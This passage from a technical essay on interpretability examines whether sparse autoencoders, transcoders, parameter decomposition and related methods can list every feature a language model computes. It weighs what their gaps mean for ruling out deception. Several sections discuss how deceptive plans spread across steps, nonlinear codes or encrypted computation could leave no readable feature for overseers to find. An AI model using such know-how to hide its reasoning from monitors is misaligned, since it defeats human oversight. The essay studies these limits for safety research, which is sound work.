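Other methods use gradients or similar measures to score the latents of a dictionary that has already been trained. *Beyond Input Activations* (2025) uses gradients from the output to find an autoencoder's most influential latents. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) scores latents on how well they capture patterns in the input and on whether they have an understandable effect on the output. Few latents scored highly on both, and discarding latents with low output scores made steering two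 to three times as effective. These methods can identify latents that researchers would have overlooked, but they can't add ones that the dictionary lacks.

### From transcoders to weights

A transcoder models a computation instead of a set of activations. It reads the input to a layer and predicts that layer's output through a small number of active latents. A cross-layer transcoder uses each latent to help predict the outputs of several layers. In Apollo's toy network, a transcoder would learn to produce x² and could ignore the by-products in the hidden units. But transcoders usually train on the squared error of the predicted activations, so strong and common features still dominate the loss. The Apollo researchers also agreed with a commenter that ordinary transcoders can learn structure the model doesn't use. If a layer only rotates points that lie on a curve, a transcoder could split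 the curve into latents when it reads the input and rotate each of them when it predicts the output.

Parameter decomposition splits a model's weights into parts. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) requires that the parts add up to the model's original parameters, that as few as possible be necessary on any one input, and that each be simple. The first version, attribution-based parameter decomposition, used parts that were each as large as the whole model, which took too much memory. The stochastic version uses smaller parts and tests them by removing random combinations. Its 2026 successor, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), also searches for the combinations whose removal does the most damage.

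Bushnaq and colleagues use VPD to write each weight matrix as

W = Σ U_c V_cᵀ + Δ

Each term U_c V_cᵀ is a subcomponent. It reads the incoming activations along one direction, V_c, and writes the result along another, U_c. Δ is whatever the subcomponents leave out. For every token, a separate network gives each subcomponent an importance g between 0 and 1. Training multiplies each subcomponent by a number between g and 1 and penalizes any resulting change in the model's output. It also penalizes high importance, so that few subcomponents count as necessary.

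A subcomponent can therefore have an importance of 0 only if removing it, alone or with any combination of the others marked unimportant, leaves the output unchanged. If two subcomponents are redundant, so that either could produce the same effect, the method cannot mark both unimportant, because removing them together would change the output. It may still mark one of them unimportant.

Bushnaq and colleagues applied VPD to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. The decomposition had about 10,000 live subcomponents, and an average of 205 were important on each token. Running only the important ones raised the model's loss from 2.71 to between 2.94 and 3.02, roughly what the original model had reached after 8 to 12% of its training. The results were also less robust than the researchers had hoped, because some combinations of supposedly unimportant subcomponents matter a great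 deal. A 20-step search for the most damaging combination changed the output moderately (a divergence of 0.83), but a 320-step search raised the divergence to 40.

For a given number of active parts, VPD preserved the model's predictions better than transcoders trained on the same model, under every counting method tried. This was partly because VPD trains on the model's output, while the transcoders had trained on activations. When the training objectives matched, VPD no longer had a clear lead, though it still did better when the test differed from the training objective. Its subcomponents were about as easy to interpret as the latents of standard transcoders, once importance values below 0.1 are ignored.

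The methods differed more in how they used extra capacity. The number of live latents in the transcoders grew almost in proportion to their size, and another check suggested that the larger transcoders were splitting features rather than discovering new ones. VPD's number of live subcomponents stayed between 6,500 and 7,000 as its capacity grew eightfold.

### Weak and rare features in the weights

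VPD should be good at finding weak features because its main losses depend on the output. Rescaling the parity's direction and the weights that read it would leave those losses unchanged. Only the penalty on Δ, which depends on the size of the leftover weights, could change.

It is less clear what happens to rare features. The subcomponents and Δ always add up to the model's weights, so the decomposition always includes the part of the weights that computes a rare feature. The penalty on Δ encourages the subcomponents to include this part, however rarely the model uses it. But separating it from the rest of the weights depends on observing it in use. Bushnaq and colleagues saw signs that some subcomponents served two unrelated computations, and a rare computation could go unnoticed in a subcomponent that also serves a common one. In the capacity test, a subcomponent counted as live only if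 it was active at least once in a million tokens, so the steady count excludes rarer ones.

In one encouraging case, Bushnaq and colleagues edited a subcomponent that helps the model complete emoticons, and successfully made the model write "o" as the mouth. They made the edit by hand. A conventional fine-tuning method, given 947 examples, did the same with fewer side effects. The researchers had picked emoticons because the model seemed to have a few subcomponents used only for completing them, so the success may not be typical.

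Very common features could also be a problem. In an online discussion of *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, a commenter worried that the method relies on each part being used on few tokens, while the circuits behind serious deception might be active on many. The reply gave the example of two subcomponents that together direct attention to recent tokens and are important on more than 96% of tokens, but conceded that VPD would have difficulty separating several circuits in one layer if the model used all of them on every token.

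### The linear centroids hypothesis

Walker, Humayun and colleagues (2026), in *The Linear Centroids Hypothesis*, keep the familiar tools but apply them to something other than activations. For a chosen part of a network, let J be the matrix that gives the change in each output for a small change in each input. The centroid is

μ = Jᵀ1

where 1 is a vector of ones. This is the gradient of the sum of the outputs, so it describes how that part of the network responds around the current input. The hypothesis is that features correspond to directions among the centroids. Calculating them takes 10 to 15% longer than extracting activations.

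To test whether centroids leave out unused features, Walker and colleagues coloured pictures of clothing and trained networks to name the garment. A linear probe could read the colour from the activations even when colour was irrelevant to the answer. It could read colour from the centroids only to the extent that colour helped predict the garment. In other tests, autoencoders trained on centroids from an image model produced latents that were more useful for classifying new images. Centroid-based probes for true statements in Llama 3.1 8B also transferred better to new datasets.

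These experiments address Apollo's concern about unused structure, but they do not test weak or rare features. Centroids could even introduce the opposite bias. Suppose a network's output is A + XOR(X, Y), which we can write as A + X + Y − 2XY. Its gradient with respect to the three inputs is (1, 1 − 2Y, 1 − 2X). We can recover X and Y, and therefore XOR(X, Y), from this gradient, but it is the same whether A is 0 or 1. A feature with a purely linear effect does not change the centroid, however strong it is in the activations. An autoencoder trained on centroids would also minimize average error, so rare features would remain at a disadvantage.

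### Choosing the data or naming the feature

The most direct way to find a rare feature is to make it common in the autoencoder's training data. Researchers can train a specialized autoencoder on text about a chosen topic, or on ordinary text with extra examples of it. By the gain formula for latents, raising a feature's prevalence from one token in a million to one in a hundred multiplies the gain from its latent by about 10,000. Anthropic used this method in its experiment with added text about biological weapons. Extra examples do not help if a feature is too weak to get a latent however common it is. Researchers must also suspect the topic in advance, though they do not need to identify the exact feature.

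A supervised probe can detect a faint feature once researchers have specified what to look for, but labelled examples are harder to collect if the feature is also rare. If it occurs once in a million tokens, finding 100 natural examples would take about 100 million tokens of text, so researchers may have to write their own.

The table rates each approach on three separate problems. The ratings for weak features are based mostly on how the training objectives work, because the published comparisons measure efficiency, steering and interpretability more than they measure whether an approach recovers known hard features.

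| Approach | Weak in activations, strong in effect | Rare | Nobody thought to look for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intervening on chosen candidates | Confirms the effect once someone has found the feature | Only with inputs that contain it | No |
| End-to-end autoencoder | Should help | Little help, because the loss is an average | Possible if common enough |
| Gradient-informed autoencoder | Should help, except where gradients understate effects | Little help | Possible if common enough |
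| Re-ranking an existing dictionary | Only if it already has a latent | Only if it already has a latent | Only if it already has a latent |
| Transcoder with standard training | Limited, because it still predicts activations | Limited; extra latents may split common features | Possible if strong and common |
| Parameter decomposition | Should help, but tested only on small models | Uncertain: the weights are all there, but perhaps not separated | Possible |
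| Linear centroids | Untested; could miss features with linear effects | Little help | Possible if common enough |
| Specialized autoencoder | No help if the penalty outweighs the signal | Yes, if the chosen data contain it | Only within the chosen topic |
| Supervised probe | Yes, if the layer holds it in a readable form | Yes, with enough labelled examples | No |

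## What a list of features can prove

Better methods can add weak or rare features to a dictionary, but to rule a feature out, researchers need to know that the dictionary is complete. In 2022, Elhage and colleagues argued for listing every feature a model computes. Researchers could then check that none of the features would produce a certain behaviour and conclude that the model will not behave that way. Elhage and colleagues compared the list to a universal quantifier, the "for all" of formal logic, because it would allow statements about every unit of a network's computation.

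They described the list as a significant step towards safety claims but noted a flaw in the simplest version of such a claim. A model that represents the world will also represent deception, for example to follow a crime novel, so finding a deception feature would not be alarming. They suggested the subtler claim that no deception feature takes part in certain circuits, which are groups of connected features that carry out a computation. This claim still requires a complete list, because a missing deception feature could take part in any of those circuits.

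### Four premises

The argument works only if all of these are true:

1. Any computation that could produce the behaviour leaves a feature in the layers that researchers study.
2. That feature corresponds to a linear direction in the activations.
3. The dictionary contains a latent for that direction.
4. The latent has the right label.

Representation bias mainly undermines the assumption that the dictionary contains the latent, because representing a faint feature does little to reduce an autoencoder's reconstruction error. It can also lead to wrong labels, as with the units that carry parity but look like units for the easy feature. The bias does not threaten the assumption of linearity, since a faint feature can still be linearly readable.

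### Behaviour without a feature behind it

Lewis Smith, a researcher at Google DeepMind, argued in 2024 against what he called the strong feature hypothesis, the view that a large enough catalogue of linear features, each with a simple meaning, would describe everything a network computes. His main counterexample is the chess program AlphaZero, which combines a neural network with a search through possible continuations. AlphaZero may choose one move over another because a deep search scored it higher. The program records the choice but may not represent the reason anywhere. Similarly, an animal can act as if it wanted to leave many descendants because of many separate habits, without representing that goal anywhere.

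If a model's deception worked like the chess program, every feature on the list could have an innocent label. Smith would be fairly surprised to find a literal tree search in a language model's weights, and offers the program only as proof that such cases are possible. But a language model reads its own earlier output, so it could spread a plan over many steps. A list of the features active at any one step might then not include the plan.

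### A code based on size

*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* adopts Smith's distinction between a weak hypothesis, that networks represent some features as linear directions, and a strong one, that they represent all features this way. Many examples support the weak hypothesis. Enumeration works only if the strong hypothesis holds, at least for every feature that matters to the behaviour in question.

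*Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations* (Csordás, Manning and colleagues, 2024) presents a counterexample to the strong hypothesis. Recurrent networks read one token at a time and update a single list of activations. The researchers trained these networks to memorize sequences of up to nine tokens, chosen at random from a set of 30, and then repeat them in order. Even the smallest networks, with 48 units, repeated 95% of the sequences without a mistake.

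The smallest networks stored a token along the same direction wherever it appeared in the sequence, and used the size of the signal to mark its position. A simplified version for three tokens is

φ = e(t₁) + 0.1e(t₂) + 0.01e(t₃)

where e(t) is the direction for token t. The sequence b, a, b produces 1.01 along b's direction and 0.1 along a's. The largest component is b, so the network outputs b and subtracts it. That leaves 0.1 along a and 0.01 along b, so the next output is a, and the last is b. Csordás and colleagues call this an onion representation because the network has to peel off one layer to reach the next.

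No linear classifier can determine from these activations whether the second token is a. Suppose one gives the directions for a and b the weights w_a and w_b. To accept the sequence b, a, b and reject b, b, b, it needs w_a > w_b. But to also reject a, b, b, it needs w_b + 0.1w_a > w_a + 0.1w_b, which means w_b > w_a.

Csordás and colleagues tested three possible codes in the trained networks. For each code, they edited the stored tokens as if the network used that code, then checked whether the network repeated the edited sequence.

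| Assumed code | 48 units | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate directions for each position | 0% | 0% | 1% | 18% | 91% | 100% |
| Separate directions for each pair of neighbouring tokens | 1% | 1% | 54% | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| Shared directions, with size marking position | 83% | 87% | 89% | 91% | 95% | 94% |

In the 64-unit networks, neither a linear probe nor one with a hidden layer could decode the whole sequence, but probes that removed each token before decoding the next could. The size-based edits worked in the larger networks, but those networks had linear directions for each position, so this success does not show that they relied on size.

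With a code like this, someone who judges a dictionary by its reconstruction could wrongly conclude that it lists every feature. In the simplified version, an autoencoder with one latent per token could reconstruct the activations perfectly. Its list of features would include "a" and "b" but not "the second token is a", which the network stores and uses. The latents' exact activation values encode that information, but a list of labels leaves them out.

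Csordás and colleagues acknowledge that onion representations suit only sequences that a network replays in a fixed order, and that they did not look for them in transformers. They suspect that large language models may be under similar pressure, because these models fit a huge number of features into relatively few dimensions. Elhage and colleagues had expected nonlinear codes to be generally inefficient. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) reviews the evidence and calls the strong claim "almost certainly false" for transformer language models, but finds linear approximations good enough to keep using.

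Some apparent counterexamples disappear when researchers redefine the feature. In one case the survey describes, linear probes on a model trained on Othello could tell black stones from white ones with only 62 to 75% accuracy, but could tell the current player's stones from the opponent's with 99% accuracy. The model's features were linear, but researchers had first probed for the stones' color instead of which player they belonged to.

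Curved features, such as days of the week arranged in a circle, need not be a problem either. In the July 2024 issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates*, Chris Olah argued that two properties matter more than whether a feature has a single direction: features combine by addition, and scaling a feature changes only its intensity. A circle can have both properties. The onion code lacks the second, because scaling a token's vector changes the token's position in the sequence.

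Even if every feature were linear, there might be too many to list. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) proves that the number of features a layer can store for later layers to read linearly may grow exponentially with the layer's number of neurons.

### Computing on encrypted data

Homomorphic encryption is a more extreme case, in which every intermediate result stays unreadable. Lampinen and colleagues cite a scheme that van Dijk and others published in 2010, which uses only whole numbers. Its simplest form has a secret odd number p and encrypts a bit m as

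c = pq + 2r + m

where q is a large random number and r a small one. To decrypt c, divide it by p and check whether the remainder is odd.

With p = 101, both 712 (7 × 101 + 2 × 2 + 1) and 411 (4 × 101 + 2 × 3 + 1) are encryptions of 1. Their sum, 1,123, leaves a remainder of 12 when divided by 101. That remainder is even, so it decrypts to 0, which is the XOR of 1 and 1. Their product, 292,632, leaves a remainder of 35, which is odd, so it decrypts to 1, the AND of 1 and 1. Addition therefore computes XOR and multiplication computes AND, and with the constant 1, these two operations can build any logical function. Someone could compute the parity of four encrypted bits by adding the four encrypted numbers, without knowing p or any of the bits. A linear probe on the encrypted numbers would have no signal to use, since one of these two encryptions of 1 is even and the other is odd.

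Trained networks seem to have little reason to compute on encrypted values. Each multiplication makes the remainder larger, and decryption fails once it exceeds p, so practical schemes need a lot of extra computation to keep it small. Demands like this may push learning systems towards simpler formats, as Lampinen and colleagues suggest. Ordinary training also does not reward a network for hiding its intermediate results. And a network has to produce a readable answer, so its own weights would have to contain the key. Encryption shows that computation need not leave readable features, but it gives little reason to expect unreadable ones in practice.

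### Why agreement between runs overstates coverage

Nobody can count the features missing from a large model's dictionary directly. Ecologists have a similar problem with wild animals, and one solution is capture–recapture. They catch and mark n₁ animals, release them, later catch n₂, and count the number m that already have a mark. If every animal is equally easy to catch, the population is about

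N ≈ n₁n₂ / m

Two training runs of an autoencoder could serve as the two catches, but some features are easier to find than others, so the formula can greatly underestimate the total. Suppose that a model has 1,000 common features, which each run finds with probability 0.9, and 9,000 rare ones, which each run finds with probability 0.05. Each run finds about 900 common features and 450 rare ones, for a total of 1,350. The two runs share about 810 common features and 23 rare ones, for a total of 833. The formula then gives about 2,190 features, although the model has 10,000.

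The overlap between the two runs is also a poor estimate of their coverage. Each run covers 13.5% of the total features, even though 62% of the features it finds appear in the other run. The overlap consists almost entirely of common features, so it measures how reliably the runs find those.

More generally, if pᵢ is the probability that a run finds feature i, the estimate comes out at about

N × (mean of p)² / (mean of p²)

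The mean of the squares is never smaller than the square of the mean, so unequal probabilities always push the estimate below N. Extra runs help slowly, since it takes 45 runs to have a 90% chance of finding a feature that has a 5% chance of appearing in each run. A feature too weak to get a latent will never appear, regardless of the number of runs.

Real autoencoders also find some latents far more reliably than others. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* compares 96 autoencoders trained on the same layer of GPT-2. About half of the latents in a run reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, while about 10% reappeared in at most 5%. The unstable latents were active on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for the stable ones. The average latent reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. This average doesn't measure the share of the model's features that a run covers,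 because it includes only latents that a run has already found, and these are disproportionately the ones that are easy to find. In the invented example, the same average would be 62%.

The estimate can instead be too high if two runs divide the same subspace differently. It also depends on what counts as a match and how long the autoencoders train. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026) uses a stricter threshold for matches than the GPT-2 study, and reports that the overlap between runs rose with training but reached only about 20% after 200 million activations. An overlap of 20% implies five times as many features as one run found, compared with only a third more for an overlap of 75%.

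Features that recur across runs also tend to be strong. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) examines vision-model latents that carried over to all four other runs. On most of the autoencoders, these latents reconstructed more of the layer's variance than random sets of the same size. Keeping only the features found in several runs may therefore make a dictionary more reliable, but also more biased towards high-variance features.

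*When can an interpretability claim be trusted?* (2026) looks for mathematical guarantees that a recovered feature still counts as recovered after a given change to the dictionary. The guarantees held in every test, but they were informative only for small changes. They could not usefully certify any feature across independently trained dictionaries, or even between two checkpoints of one training run.

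### Labels that sound right

People can still miss a latent in the dictionary if its label is wrong. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* also describes autoencoders trained on a GPT-2 with random weights. That model had learned nothing about language, yet automatically written explanations of the autoencoders' latents could still get high scores. A plausible label is therefore weak evidence that a latent matches something the model has learned.

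Researchers usually label a latent by looking at the inputs that activate it, and Smith points out that this works badly for features with a purely internal role. For instance, a variable that counts the repetitions of some internal procedure need not correspond to anything in the text. In small language models, Smith also studied latents that seemed to track whether a noun was singular or plural, but the examples that activated them most strongly suggested something more specific. A reader who relied on those examples would have missed the latents' role in the model's grammar.

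### Searching without a complete list

Olah compares missing features to dark matter and acknowledges that the list may never be complete. Olah also likens a dictionary to a telescope. Early telescopes showed only the brightest stars, and better ones reveal fainter stars, but much of the sky may stay out of reach. Olah suggests studying the rarest features indirectly, and leaves open whether new methods could be efficient enough to find them.

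Olah's view that rare features matter less is reasonable for explaining a model's typical behaviour, but not for ruling out dangerous behaviour. If a model writes a trillion tokens a day, a feature that is active once in a billion tokens is active about 1,000 times a day. AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* makes a related objection, that reducing a model to its core features loses the unusual cases that safety depends on. This objection is stronger against using a dictionary as a substitute for the model than against using one to find things worth investigating.

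Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) defend this second use in *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, arguing that sparse autoencoders are more useful when researchers don't know which concept to look for. The autoencoders had done worse than simple baselines in two large evaluations, one of which included 113 classification tasks, and Google DeepMind's interpretability team had made sparse autoencoder research a lower priority. Peng and colleagues observe that in such evaluations, researchers choose a concept in advance and use the autoencoder to detect it or to steer the model with it.

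In one study, a language model wrote a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". A latent for "rabbit" was active before the model began the second line, which suggested that the model had planned its rhyme, and interventions confirmed this. In another example, researchers used latents to identify concepts that might make people click on news headlines. Once researchers have named such a concept, they can label the headlines directly and test the idea without the autoencoder. A missing latent may prevent a discovery, but it does not invalidate the discoveries they make. Those discoveries will still be a biased sample if the dictionary favours strong and common features.

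Lampinen and colleagues also grant that an incomplete analysis can yield real understanding, because the easy features that researchers find first do play a causal role in a network's behaviour. For a more complete understanding, they recommend describing the system's behaviour as fully as possible and then checking which representations drive each part of it. In their small perceptrons, this would show that the strongest patterns cannot account for the parity answers, so the analysis must have missed something. Nobody can list every behaviour of a language model, but an unexplained one at least gives researchers a place to start looking for missing features.

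Statements from 2026 show no consensus that a complete list is within reach. In their survey, Barez and colleagues describe pursuing complete understanding as one of six research orientations, alongside a pragmatic one that aims at particular safety tasks. They warn that safety guarantees built on incomplete understanding may fail unexpectedly. In the May 2026 version of their paper, Templeton and colleagues still hope that interpretability could provide a "test set for safety", which would show whether a model that seems safe in training will be safe in use. They find it encouraging that latents trained only on text also responded to images, but caution against inferring too much from this.

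### Claims of presence and claims of absence

An incomplete list limits some claims much more than others.

| Claim | Evidence needed | Could an undiscovered feature refute it? |
|---|---|---|
| This layer contains information about X | A simple probe that works on new inputs | No |
| Changing the activations along this direction changes the answer | An intervention on the model | No |
| The model refuses only because of X | An intervention, and evidence against other mechanisms | Yes |
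| No feature for X exists in this model | All four premises of the enumeration argument | Yes |

A claim that a feature is present can still be wrong for other reasons. Activations that predict a refusal may not cause it. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* also points out that the result of an intervention on one prompt may not apply to others. Researchers can address both problems by further testing the feature they found, without knowing what else the model computes.

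The claim about refusals is partly a claim of absence because of the word "only", even though the claim sounds like one of presence. Explanations of a model's behaviour often leave the "only" unstated.

A search that finds nothing is still some evidence of absence. Suppose that a researcher thinks there is a probability π that a model has a certain dangerous feature, and that the search would find it, if it existed, with probability q. If the search finds nothing and never raises false alarms, the probability falls to

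π(1 − q) / (1 − πq)

Suppose the probability that a model computes a feature is 10% before a search. If the search finds 90% of such features, failing to find this one lowers the probability to about 1%. If it finds only 5% of them, the probability falls only to 9.5%. In the capture–recapture example, a researcher who mistook the 62% overlap for coverage would calculate 4%, but the correct figure for a rare feature would be 9.5%. The estimate of q, the fraction of such features the search finds, has to come from features of the same kind. A high success rate on common concepts, or even the 60% of London boroughs with latents in Claude 3 Sonnet's largest dictionary, is weak evidence of how often a search would find a feature that is both rarer and harder to compute.
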